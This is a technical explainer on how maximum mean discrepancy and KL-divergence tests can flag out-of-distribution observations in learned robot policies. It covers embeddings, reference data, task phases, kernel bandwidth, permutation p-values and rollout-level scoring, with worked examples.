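# Maximum mean discrepancy and KL-divergence tests for detecting out-of-distribution observations in robot policies

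## What a robot policy sees and what a monitor must decide

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. Statisticians use them to judge whether two sets of data came from the same source. In robotics, a runtime monitor, which is a program that runs alongside a learned controller, can use them to compare the robot's recent sensor data with data from conditions the controller has handled well. The monitor raises an alarm when the difference grows too large. Learned controllers need such a monitor because their behaviour becomes hard to predict in conditions their training data did not cover, and a robot arm that moves incorrectly can break things or hurt people.

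### From observation to action

A robot policy is a learned controller that turns the robot's observations into actions. The policies here learn by imitation. A person or a scripted program performs the task many times while sensors record it, and training adjusts a neural network until its actions match the recorded ones.

In the doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, which draws partly on work published in 2024, Agia (2026) trained a policy of this kind to close a simulated box with two mobile robot arms. A script generated the 50 training demonstrations by moving the grippers through a series of waypoints. The arms must shut the box's three lids within 120 time steps, or 24 seconds.

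The policy takes as input a point cloud, which is a set of three-dimensional points on the surfaces of the objects, and readings of the robot's own position. Agia preferred point clouds to camera images because a 5% change in an object's size may hardly show in an image. An encoder, the first part of the network, compresses the point cloud into a short vector of numbers called an embedding. The rest of the network starts from random numbers and removes noise over 100 rounds, guided by the embedding and the position readings, until the numbers form a plausible plan of movement. A policy that works this way is called a diffusion policy. It outputs an action chunk, here 16 future actions, each made up of velocities and gripper commands for both arms. The robot carries out the first four actions in 0.8 seconds, and then the policy computes a new chunk from a new observation. A rollout is one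 complete execution of the task, ending in success or failure, and involves at most 30 of these cycles.

Camera-based policies work the same way. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) passes one or two colour images through ResNet-18, a standard image network, to obtain the embedding. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), the embedding has 1,056 numbers: two blocks of 512 for the images and two of 16 for the robot's pose. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that also take a written instruction, turn observations into internal vectors and then into actions too. The embedding is a convenient place to attach a monitor because whatever the encoder discards cannot affect the actions.

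### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training inputs. A robot policy breaks this assumption because its actions influence its future inputs, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If a gripper stops a centimetre short of a lid, the next observation shows it in a position that may not appear in any demonstration. The policy then has less relevant training data to draw on, so its next error is likely to be larger.

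*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a policy's errors can compound. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the demonstrator visited, and the task lasts T steps. If an error did not affect later steps, the expected number of errors would be Tε. But a single error can take the robot off the demonstrated path, after which it may err at every remaining step. Such an error can happen at any of the T steps and lead to up to T errors, so the bound is T²ε. For the 30 cycles of the box task and an error rate of 1%, Tε is 0.3 and T²ε is 9. The second figure is a worst case, though in some problems the expected number of errors does grow quadratically with T.

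Robots can do even worse, because their actions are continuous quantities such as velocities. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for smooth, deterministic policies, the error in execution can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with task length, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof does not cover diffusion policies or action chunks, and both reduced the problem in the paper's simulations.

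Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, asked why robots do better when they execute several actions before taking a new observation. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. They found that this mattered, but that the demonstrator's use of memory mattered much more. A human demonstrator remembers what happened ten seconds ago, but most policies receive only the last frame or two. Such a policy can go wrong even in a state that the demonstrations cover thoroughly, because its observation lacks information the demonstrator used. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar states would miss this failure.

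### Three questions with different answers

"Is something wrong?" can mean at least three things to the designer of a monitor.

To decide whether a single observation is unusual, a monitor compares its embedding with a reference sample of embeddings from familiar conditions, taken from training data or successful rollouts. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots in shops, fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the embeddings of every training time step. It then classifies the robot's current state by its distance from that mixture as in-distribution (drawn from the distribution that produced the reference data), mildly out-of-distribution, or strongly out-of-distribution.

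A monitor may have to decide whether a stretch of execution comes from a different distribution than good rollouts do, which can happen even when each observation looks normal on its own. For example, an arm that hovers beside a lid for ten seconds produces a dozen embeddings that each match some moment of a good rollout, although no good rollout contains a dozen of them in a row. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for streams of robot data and guarantees a limit on the probability of an alarm when the distribution has not changed.

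*Will the task fail?* This question is about an outcome. For the box, failure means a lid is still open after 24 seconds. That depends on how well the policy copes, which the distance between two sets of embeddings does not directly measure.

Some methods are designed to detect only the unfamiliar conditions that make a policy perform worse. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) tests whether the policy performs worse in a handful of new environments, so a harmless change should not trigger the detector. In its grasping experiment, the detector flagged bowls after four environments and did not flag mugs. *VLA-Scope* (2026) instead uses one stage to classify the input as familiar or unfamiliar and another to estimate the risk of failure from that classification, the actions so far and the policy's internal vectors.

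Crossing familiarity with outcome gives four cases, illustrated here with the box.

| | The task succeeds | The task fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar observations** | The box has a size the demonstrations covered, and all three lids close. | The box has a size the demonstrations covered. The arms stall in an ordinary-looking pose and one lid stays open. |
| **Unfamiliar observations** | The box is larger than any in the demonstrations, and the lids close anyway. | The box is larger than any in the demonstrations, and an arm collides with a lid. |

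All four cases can occur in practice. Agia's policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts when the box's dimensions were within the range of its demonstrations, and in 41% when they were outside it. A rollout that begins with a familiar box may still drift into unfamiliar states before it fails, so the remaining 9% may not all belong in the top right cell. That cell holds only in-distribution failures in the strict sense, which are failed rollouts whose observations are no more unusual than those of successful ones.

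Römer and colleagues sorted their rollouts into the same four groups to describe how a good failure score should behave. The score should be lowest for familiar successes, higher for unfamiliar successes, higher still for familiar failures, and highest for unfamiliar failures. The middle two groups are hard to rank correctly, and a score that measures only novelty tends to reverse them.

### Comparing two samples

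MMD and KL divergence are most directly useful for deciding whether a stretch of execution is out of distribution. The standard tool for this is the two-sample test, which compares a reference sample with a second sample, often a test window of embeddings from the last few seconds.

The test starts from the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. It then computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the samples differ. MMD computes this statistic from average similarities within and between the samples, and KL divergence from the logarithm of the ratio of two probability densities. Even samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the test uses a p-value to judge whether the statistic is unusually large. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

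*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes a permutation test for MMD, which obtains the p-value by shuffling. For example, if the reference sample has 200 embeddings and the test window has 10, the tester pools all 210, picks 10 at random as the window, and computes the distance again. The tester repeats this 999 times. If 20 of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021, because the real arrangement counts as one of the thousand. A tester who fixed a significance level of 0.05 in advance would reject the null hypothesis. The test is valid only if the embeddings are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, and consecutive video frames fit that condition poorly because they are nearly copies of one another.

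Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the distributions differ. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of independent observations, so a test on a short window may miss a real change. It also depends on the embedding; the malware paper notes that the same data can give different results in different representations. A small p-value means that the samples would be surprising if they came from the same distribution. It is not the probability that they did, or the probability that the robot will fail. With enough data, even a trivial change in lighting will produce a small p-value.

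### Where the second sample comes from

A single camera frame yields one embedding, which is a single point, but a distance between distributions requires two distributions. The designer of a monitor must therefore choose where the second one comes from. There are three approaches in the literature, and they lead to quite different monitors.

The most direct option is to wait and collect a window of embeddings. At one embedding every 0.8 seconds, collecting ten takes about a third of the 24 seconds allowed for the box task, and a collision may be over before the window fills. A short window also covers only one phase of the task, such as the approach to a lid, so it differs from a reference sample pooled over entire rollouts even when the robot is working normally. The comparison is easier when the result isn't needed immediately. *VANE* (2026), which concerns adapting VLAs during use, computes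 MMD offline between the visual features of a whole evaluation suite and those of the training data, and warns that the result does not measure how hard the tasks are for a robot acting in a closed loop.

With a probabilistic encoder, a monitor can compute a KL score from one image, because the encoder outputs a distribution with a mean and a spread for each latent variable instead of a single value. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of $\beta$-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) computes the KL divergence between these distributions and a standard normal distribution for every image, then smooths the values over a sliding window to detect lasting changes. The spread represents the encoder's uncertainty about one image, not the variation among images in a window, so KL scores based on the two are not interchangeable.

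A diffusion policy can supply the third kind of sample, because it produces different action chunks for the same observation when it starts from different random numbers. Agia drew 32 chunks per cycle in the box task and 256 in tasks with more varied solutions, then measured how far the plans for the same future moments had shifted from one cycle to the next. *EVE* (2025) uses MMD in the same way. This comparison uses the policy's previous plan as its reference and needs no training data. A large distance means the policy has changed its plan, which may or may not be because the observation is unfamiliar.

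### Scoring a monitor over whole rollouts

A test has an error rate per decision, but an operator cares about whole rollouts. A monitor that checks 30 times per rollout has 30 chances to raise a false alarm, so Agia uses two measures that count rollouts. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with at least one alarm, and the detection rate is the share of failed rollouts with at least one. Some papers report the complements of these rates. For example, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) gives bounds on missed detections, which are failures without an alarm. The evaluator has to let a rollout run to its end to tell a false alarm from a true one, so Agia ran the detectors on recorded rollouts.

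A monitor that identifies unfamiliar boxes perfectly would still make errors when judged on whether it predicts failure. At Agia's success rates for the box, 100 rollouts with familiar boxes and 100 with unfamiliar ones would produce 68 failures, 59 of them with unfamiliar boxes, and 132 successes, 41 of them with unfamiliar boxes. A monitor that raised an alarm for every unfamiliar box and for nothing else would therefore detect 87% of the failures and raise false alarms in 31% of the successful rollouts.

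Published detection and false-alarm rates often come from few rollouts. Agia's test of a real robot pushing a chair under a table had ten successes and ten failures, so a single false alarm adds 10 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

Detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed rollout. Agia reports it in seconds, while *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) reports the elapsed fraction of the episode, averaged over failed rollouts. Römer and colleagues divide it by the maximum length of the task and exclude failures that the monitor missed. Because of this exclusion, a monitor's average can improve when it misses failures that become apparent late.

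Detection time is also hard to interpret without the two rates. On a chair-pushing task, one of the baselines that Römer and colleagues tested had a detection time of 0.00, the best possible value. But its balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts that raised no alarm, was only 0.50. A monitor that flagged every rollout at the first step would get the same scores. A monitor that waits until the last step is likely to have high accuracy, but its alarms come too late to be useful. Römer and colleagues therefore give each detected failure a credit of one minus its normalised detection time, so an alarm halfway through counts half as much as an immediate one.

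## Choosing the embedding and the reference data

A distance between two sets of embeddings can only reflect differences that the embeddings retain, and it is measured relative to the reference data that the designer has chosen as familiar. The designer chooses the embedding and the reference data before applying any statistical test, and a good test cannot make up for a bad choice of either.

### The policy's encoder and general image encoders

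The policy's own encoder is the obvious source of embeddings. Römer and colleagues argue that an anomaly in the vector that the actions depend on is a better sign of trouble than an anomaly in the raw image. They also argue that because the encoder already extracts useful features, a novelty detector can learn from a small set of successful rollouts. The disadvantage is that the encoder was trained only to produce good actions on the demonstrations, not to separate unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones, so two quite different scenes can have similar embeddings.

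Agia compared the policy's encoder with two general image encoders, ResNet-18 and CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. This training gives CLIP's embeddings a more orderly structure, so the distances between them are easier to interpret. But CLIP's embeddings also reflect things that cannot influence the policy. In Agia's chair-pushing task, segmentation software isolated the relevant objects for the policy's encoder, so a visitor standing in the background would change the CLIP embedding of the camera image but not the policy's embedding. A slightly larger chair might change only the policy's embedding.

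The designer must also decide whether to include the robot's own position. Agia found that adding the gripper positions made no difference. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained novelty scores on image features and robot state together, and found that the scores sometimes depended on simple features of the state, such as whether the gripper was open, at the expense of the images. The features with the largest spread also dominate an ordinary distance. *VLA-Scope* deals with a similar imbalance between image and text features by multiplying the standardised text features by 0.005.

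### Layers and pooling in a VLA

A VLA has more places to read a vector from. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) took vectors from three points in a VLA called Pi0: the output of the vision encoder, the output of the language model that combines the images with the instruction, and the action expert, which generates the action chunk.

The vision vectors describe the scene but not the instruction. If an operator replaces "pick up the milk" with "pick up the ketchup" while the same objects are on the table, only the multimodal and action vectors can change. The action vectors are closest to the robot's behaviour, but they are noisy. Pi0 produces actions by refining random numbers in ten rounds, and Ruiz and colleagues read the action vectors in the first round, when the input is still random. They reused the same random numbers each time they processed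 a given frame. A monitor that drew new ones would get different embeddings from identical images.

The multimodal and action vectors retain much physical detail. Ruiz and colleagues fitted linear regressions to predict the object's position from these vectors. Regressions fitted in familiar conditions predicted poorly in changed conditions, but refitting them on the changed data restored most of their accuracy. The vectors often still contained the position information, arranged differently, so a large distance between embeddings need not mean that the encoder has stopped representing where the object is.

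Each of these layers outputs one vector per token, which may be an image patch, a piece of a word or a future action. Mean pooling, the usual way to get a single embedding, averages these vectors. Suppose a misplaced bowl covers four of an image's 256 patches. If the bowl shifts each of those four vectors by the same amount, the average moves by only 1/64 of that amount. If the camera has moved, all 256 vectors change, and the average can move by the full amount.

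Results from *VLA-Scope* partly fit this account. It pools the image tokens of OpenVLA, another VLA, and uses a classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar starting scenes. The classifier detected 100% of camera changes and 61% of object layout changes, with false alarms on 6.2% of familiar scenes. But it detected only 72.5% of lighting changes, which usually affect the whole image, so dilution cannot be the only reason for misses. The classifier's training data also included examples of every kind of change, which a distance to familiar data does not use.

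Designers can limit the dilution by pooling smaller groups of tokens. Ruiz and colleagues averaged the vision tokens of each camera separately and joined the results, so that averaging across cameras would not hide a change in the wrist camera's view. *VLA-Scope* pools text and image tokens separately. For its later risk estimates, it uses the vector at the last token of the prompt instead of pooling. Regions of an image could also be pooled separately, but this would make the embedding longer.

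### Reducing the number of dimensions

Longer embeddings can require more reference data. Agia scored each embedding by its Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean, which measures displacement in each direction relative to the reference data's spread in that direction. He found this score more stable than scores based on the 1, 5 or 10 most similar reference embeddings. But computing it requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is possible only with more reference embeddings than dimensions. Ten rollouts of 30 cycles each supply 300 embeddings, too few if each embedding has 1,056 dimensions.

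Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the vectors by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. *VLA-Scope* uses it to reduce 4,096 numbers to 32. PCA is risky in a novelty monitor because an unfamiliar object may shift the embedding in a direction along which familiar data hardly vary, and PCA drops those directions first.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) paired several dimensionality reductions with two-sample tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class, among other changes, and varied both the strength of the change and the share of images affected. PCA and the autoencoders, which are networks built to compress an image and reconstruct it, each reduced an image to 32 numbers. Another reduction used the class probabilities from an image classifier.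 MMD compared all dimensions together, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests compared each dimension separately, with a correction for the number of tests. These are some of the detection accuracies for different numbers of test images, averaged over all the simulated changes.

| Test and representation | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
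| MMD after PCA | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| MMD after an untrained autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| MMD on class probabilities | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Separate tests on class probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

MMD worked best with an autoencoder that had random weights, so the gain from dimensionality reduction did not depend on training. Testing each class probability separately worked best overall. Most robot policies output movements rather than class probabilities, so this result doesn't apply to them directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a joint test such as MMD always performs best.

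The low figures for ten images matter most for a robot because its test window may be no longer than that. Even for the strongest changes, MMD with the untrained autoencoder reached only 0.34 with ten images and 0.57 with fifty. These images were also separate examples, whereas consecutive robot observations are correlated. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data as an open problem.

They also pointed out that a reduction maps many inputs to the same output, so it is easy to construct a change in the inputs that leaves the reduced data the same. They guessed that such changes would be rare unless an attacker designed them. That guess is less safe to rely on for a robot, because an encoder may discard the detail that causes a failure.

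### Task phase and the pooled reference

One experiment in *Failing Loudly* used photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. When Rabanser and colleagues shuffled the views before splitting them into two samples, the tests found no difference. When one sample held views from 0 to 175 degrees and the other held views from 180 to 355 degrees, the tests found a clear difference, although the classifier worked equally well on both.

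A short window of observations may cover only part of a robot's task. If a task has four phases of equal length (reach, grasp, carry and place), the reference sample pools embeddings from all four, while a window of ten embeddings recorded during reaching contains only reaching. The null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution is therefore false, even though the robot is working normally.

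Suppose a permutation test compares a window of ten embeddings, all showing reaching, with 200 reference embeddings, 50 of which also show reaching. The chance that a shuffled window contains only reaching is about two in a million, so almost every shuffled distance is smaller than the real one. The p-value is then 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles. The monitor would therefore raise an alarm in every phase of every successful rollout.

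The distance itself has the same problem. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the window, plus the average similarity within the reference, minus twice the average similarity between the two. Suppose two embeddings from the same phase have an average similarity of 0.8, and two from different phases 0.2. The average similarity within the pooled reference is then ¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.35, and so is the average between a normal window and the reference. The squared MMD for a normal window is 0.8 + 0.35 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.45. If an unfamiliar object lowers the window's similarity to its own phase in the reference from 0.8 to 0.5, the squared MMD rises only to 0.60.

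One remedy is to compare the window with reference embeddings from the same phase or time step.

| Window | Pooled reference | Matched by phase | Matched by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and on schedule | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal in appearance, one phase behind | 0.45 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Unfamiliar object, on schedule | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Matching by phase makes the unfamiliar object stand out by 0.60 instead of 0.15, but it hides a stall, because a robot stuck in the carrying phase still matches the carrying reference. Matching by time exposes the stall, but it gives the same large distance, twice that of the unfamiliar object, to a robot that is merely slow. Both methods leave less data for each comparison. Ten rollouts of 30 cycles provide 300 embeddings, but only 75 for each phase and ten for each time step. Matching by phase also depends on recognising the phase correctly, which may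 fail in unfamiliar conditions.

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) addresses the general case where the reference and new data contain different mixtures of contexts. Its test compares the two distributions within each context and averages the differences over the contexts present in the new data. In the paper's calibration experiments, only the mixture of contexts changed, so a sound test should have raised alarms no more often than its significance level allowed. A version that averaged over both the reference and the new contexts was badly miscalibrated. If the context is the task phase, a window recorded during reaching should therefore be compared with reference data from reaching, not grasping.

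Another remedy is to compare the whole execution so far with equally long beginnings of successful rollouts. Normal executions then contain similar mixtures of phases, and a stall shows up as too much of one phase. This delays detection, because a few strange embeddings count for less as the execution grows. Römer and colleagues found a related effect when they added up scores from the start of a rollout. The sums detected failures very late, mostly because failed rollouts last longer.

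A designer can instead keep the pooled reference and learn the normal range of distances by sliding the window along successful rollouts that are not in the reference. In the example, the threshold would be somewhat above 0.45. This works less well when the phases differ in length. If carrying takes 70% of the time and each other phase takes 10%, a normal carrying window has a squared MMD of 0.07 and a normal grasping window has 0.79. A single threshold would have to be above 0.79 to avoid flagging normal grasping, so it would miss the unfamiliar object during carrying, where the squared MMD is 0.49. Römer et al. and Xu et al. let the threshold change over time for a similar reason, since normal scores vary considerably within a rollout.

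### Demonstrations or successful rollouts

Demonstrations are the easiest reference data to obtain because they already exist. However, the data the policy learned from may differ from what the robot observes when it acts. Agia's policy for the chair learned from 15 videos of people pushing it, from which software extracted hand positions and object shapes. Even when a person demonstrates with the robot itself, the policy may later pause or approach an object differently than the person did. A monitor that uses demonstrations as its reference can wrongly flag these differences as unfamiliar conditions.

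The policy's own successful rollouts include such habits and cover conditions in which the policy has succeeded, but they are few because collecting them takes robot time. Römer and colleagues used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one, both to train the novelty detector and to set the threshold. Their guarantee on false alarms requires separate sets, though they report that using one set for both worked well. Agia avoided the worst effect of this reuse by removing each rollout from the reference before scoring it. Otherwise, the reference would contain every embedding being scored and its near-identical neighbours, making normal scores lower than they will be in use.

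Xu and colleagues combined the two sources by training their scores on demonstrations and setting the thresholds from successful rollouts. The policy's ordinary departures from the demonstrations could then raise the thresholds instead of causing alarms.

### Near-failures in the reference

A rollout counts as successful because of how it ended, so it may still contain a dropped object or a narrow miss. Including such moments in the reference data makes similar ones harder to detect later, to a degree that depends on the score. If the score is the distance to the nearest reference embedding, one recorded slip can make every later slip of that kind look normal. MMD averages over all pairs of embeddings, so a slip that makes up 1% of the reference data has a small effect.

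Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they changed the conditions of real towel-folding and cleaning tasks. Many of the successful rollouts were slow or jerky, and most novelty scores were worse for them than for successes in the original conditions. Thresholds from the original conditions flagged most of these successes as failures. Including successes from the changed conditions when setting the thresholds accounts for the rougher behaviour, but it also makes the monitor less likely to flag that behaviour. Xu and colleagues suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures, but that depends on what the operator will accept rather than on statistics.

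Demonstrations can also include disturbances on purpose. In the towel task, a person pulled the towel out of place during folding, and the training data sometimes included recoveries from such a disturbance. Those recordings help the policy recover, but they also make the monitor treat a displaced towel as in-distribution. A designer who wants the monitor to flag a displaced towel has to remove those segments from the reference data but keep them in the policy's training data.

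### When the policy changes

Fine-tuning a policy changes its encoder, so old and new embeddings may no longer be comparable. Ruiz and colleagues trained Pi0 on ten tasks in succession, mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks, and passed the same recorded frames through earlier and later versions. They used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) to score how similar the two sets of vectors were in structure, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original conditions, the structure changed little at any layer. In altered conditions, such as a new camera position, the vision encoder's score was at most 0.02 lower than in the original ones. The action expert changed most, though its vectors are also the noisiest.

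Reference embeddings stored before fine-tuning may be unsafe to reuse even if their CKA score with the new embeddings is high. CKA subtracts the mean from each set of vectors and ignores rotations. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every embedding, the score would be exactly 1, but MMD or a Mahalanobis distance could flag familiar scenes as out-of-distribution because their embeddings had moved away from the stored ones.

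The conditions that the policy can handle also change as it learns new tasks. Just after learning each task in one set, Pi0 succeeded in 52% of rollouts in altered conditions. That rate fell by about 40 percentage points on average as it learned the other tasks, while success in the original conditions fell by less than three points. The result comes from one model and one training run, but it means that a successful rollout recorded from a new camera position last month may show conditions in which today's version fails.

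To rebuild the reference, the operator therefore passes the old observations through the new encoder, which is possible only if someone kept the raw images and not just the embeddings. The operator then collects fresh rollouts from the new version of the policy, because it may move differently and succeed in different places. With a fixed encoder such as CLIP, the operator needs only the fresh rollouts.

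## Testing a window of embeddings with maximum mean discrepancy

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definition of MMD, two ways to estimate it and several tests. Most of the paper's theory allows the two samples to differ in size, but the smallest samples in its experiments on real data had 25 points. A robot monitor usually has a reference sample of hundreds of embeddings and a test window of about ten, and the small window causes most of the difficulties.

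### Mean embeddings and kernels

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the points and σ is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Identical points score 1, points one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and points three bandwidths apart score 0.01.

For any location t in the space of embeddings, one can average the similarity between t and points drawn from a distribution P. Doing this for every t gives a smooth function that is high wherever P has much of its probability. Statisticians call this function the mean embedding of P, which is confusing here because it is not a vector computed by the robot's encoder. MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of two distributions. Its square expands into the three average similarities used in the four-phase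 example:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E stands for the expected value.

The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition. MMD is the largest difference between a function's average over P and its average over Q, among functions in a class that excludes those that vary too sharply. The function that produces this difference is proportional to one mean embedding minus the other. When a window raises an alarm, an engineer can evaluate this function at each frame to see which frames lie where the window is dense and the reference is sparse.

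A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, in which case MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical. Gaussian kernels are characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because its MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails.

This guarantee applies to the distributions themselves, and a finite sample may not reveal a difference between them. In an example from Gretton and colleagues, Q is the distribution that picks at random from 100 points drawn from P. Q differs from P, but ten draws from Q contain no repeats 63% of the time. Ten distinct draws are an ordinary sample from P, so no test can then tell the difference, whatever its kernel.

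### A worked example

In a small example, the reference sample has the values 0, 1 and 2, the test window has the values 5, 6 and 7, and the Gaussian kernel has a bandwidth of 1. Two pairs in the reference are one unit apart and have a kernel value of 0.607 each, and one pair is two units apart and has a kernel value of 0.135. Their average is 0.449. The window has the same spacing, so its average is also 0.449. The nine pairs that combine a reference value with a window value are 3 to 7 units apart, and their average kernel value is 0.001. The squared MMD is 0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.001, or about 0.896.

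This calculation uses the unbiased estimate, which leaves out each point's similarity to itself. Its errors average to zero over repeated samples, so it is often slightly negative when the distributions are the same. The biased estimate includes the self-similarities, which all equal 1 for a Gaussian kernel, and gives 1.263.

The bias shrinks as the window grows. If different embeddings in a window of n have an average pairwise similarity of s, the self-similarities add (1 − s)/n to the squared distance. For s = 0.8, they add 0.10 in a window of two and 0.02 in a window of ten. A monitor that uses the biased estimate while its window is filling will therefore compute inflated distances at the start of every rollout.

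The example also shows that the MMD levels off as the window moves further away. If the window held 50, 51 and 52 instead, the squared MMD would rise only from 0.896 to 0.899, because the similarity between the samples is already close to zero and can't fall much further. With a Gaussian kernel, we can therefore tell that a window is several bandwidths away from anything familiar, but not how much further away it is.

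### Choosing the bandwidth

The same six values give very different distances at different bandwidths.

| Bandwidth σ | Unbiased squared MMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.181 |
| 1 | 0.896 |
| 4 | 0.946 |
| 10 | 0.224 |
| 100 | 0.002 |

When the bandwidth σ is very small, each point is similar only to itself under the kernel, so the kernel can't show which points are neighbours. When σ is very large, all points are nearly equally similar. The squared MMD is then roughly the squared distance between the two sample means divided by σ², and differences in spread or shape hardly affect it.

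As a compromise between these extremes, Gretton and colleagues use a heuristic that sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. The 15 distances among the six values have a median of 4, which happens to give the highest figure in the table. Gretton and colleagues note that choosing σ from the data being tested can, in principle, change how the statistic behaves when the distributions are the same, though they saw little effect in practice. For a robot monitor, there is another reason to compute σ once, from reference data alone. If σ changed with every window, the MMD values would be on different scales, and a fixed alarm threshold would not mean the same thing from one window to the next.

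The median rule works poorly when the reference pools several phases of a task. With four phases of equal length, about three quarters of all pairs in the reference come from different phases, so the median is a distance between phases. Suppose that median is 10, and an unfamiliar object increases the distance between embeddings within a phase from 2 to 4. The similarity then falls from 0.98 to 0.92 with σ = 10, but from 0.61 to 0.14 with σ = 2. A designer who wants to detect changes within a phase can instead take the median over pairs from the same phase.

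### How small a p-value can be

When the two distributions are the same, the values that the squared MMD takes depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution P. The permutation test estimates these values by shuffling the points between the two samples, but the number of possible shuffles is small when there are few points.

The six values in the example can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. The real division gives 0.896, and so does its mirror image, in which 5, 6 and 7 are the reference and 0, 1 and 2 are the window. None of the other 18 divisions gives more than 0.08. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1. This is the lowest p-value possible with three points a side, so a test at a significance level of 0.05 would never reject the null hypothesis. With five points a side, there are 252 divisions and the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

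With ten embeddings in the window and 200 in the reference, there are so many possible divisions that only the number of shuffles limits how low the p-value can be. The number of divisions matters again if the designer splits the reference by time step. With ten calibration rollouts, each time step has ten reference embeddings, and a single new embedding can be exchanged with any of them. This gives 11 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 rollouts. These p-values are valid only if the observations are interchangeable, and successive video frames are not.

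Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that hold for any distribution and need no shuffling. For two samples of m points each, a kernel with values between 0 and 1, and a significance level α, their test rejects the null hypothesis when the biased MMD (not squared) exceeds √(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))). With ten points per sample and α = 0.05, this threshold is 1.54. But the MMD for such a kernel cannot exceed √2, about 1.41, so the test can never reject. Rejection requires at least 12 points per sample and becomes likely only with many more.

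The threshold that holds for all distributions is so conservative that it can miss real differences. In their experiments comparing gene measurements from healthy and cancerous tissue, with 25 tissue samples on each side, the test using this threshold missed the difference in all 1,000 trials, while a resampling test missed it in 1%.

### The cost of computing the distance

An MMD estimate compares every point with every other, so doubling the data quadruples the work. Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues (2022) argue in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* that this rules out the ordinary estimators for continuous monitoring. They consider data streams that keep growing, but a robot monitor with a fixed reference sample needs much less computation.

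The 44,850 similarities among 300 reference embeddings need computing only once. A new window of ten requires 3,000 similarities with the reference and 45 within the window. Moving the window forward by one embedding requires only 309 new similarities. A permutation test adds little computation, because shuffling changes which similarities enter each average but not the similarities themselves. The amount of computation becomes a concern mainly when the reference contains every frame of a large training set, in which case a designer can use a random subset.

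Gretton and colleagues also describe a faster estimate that uses each observation only once. It is much noisier for the same amount of data, so they recommend it when data are plentiful and computing time is limited. It is a poor fit for a robot with ten embeddings in its window, which has little data and enough time to compute the slower estimate.

### What a window adds to a single frame

A monitor could avoid waiting for a window by treating the latest embedding as a sample of size one. The unbiased estimate is then undefined, because the window contains no pairs. The biased estimate still works, and with a Gaussian kernel it simplifies considerably. The average similarity within the reference is a constant, and the new embedding's similarity to itself is always 1. Only the average similarity between the new embedding and the reference can vary:

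MMD² = constant − 2 × (average similarity to the reference)

That average is a kernel density estimate, up to a fixed multiplier. This standard method estimates a probability density by placing a small bell curve on each reference point and adding up the curves. MMD is a sound way to score single frames, but it adds nothing to the density estimate because both rank the frames in exactly the same order, with the lowest density receiving the largest distance. For the reference values 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance is 0.16 for a new value of 1, 0.47 for 2 and 1.63 for 5.

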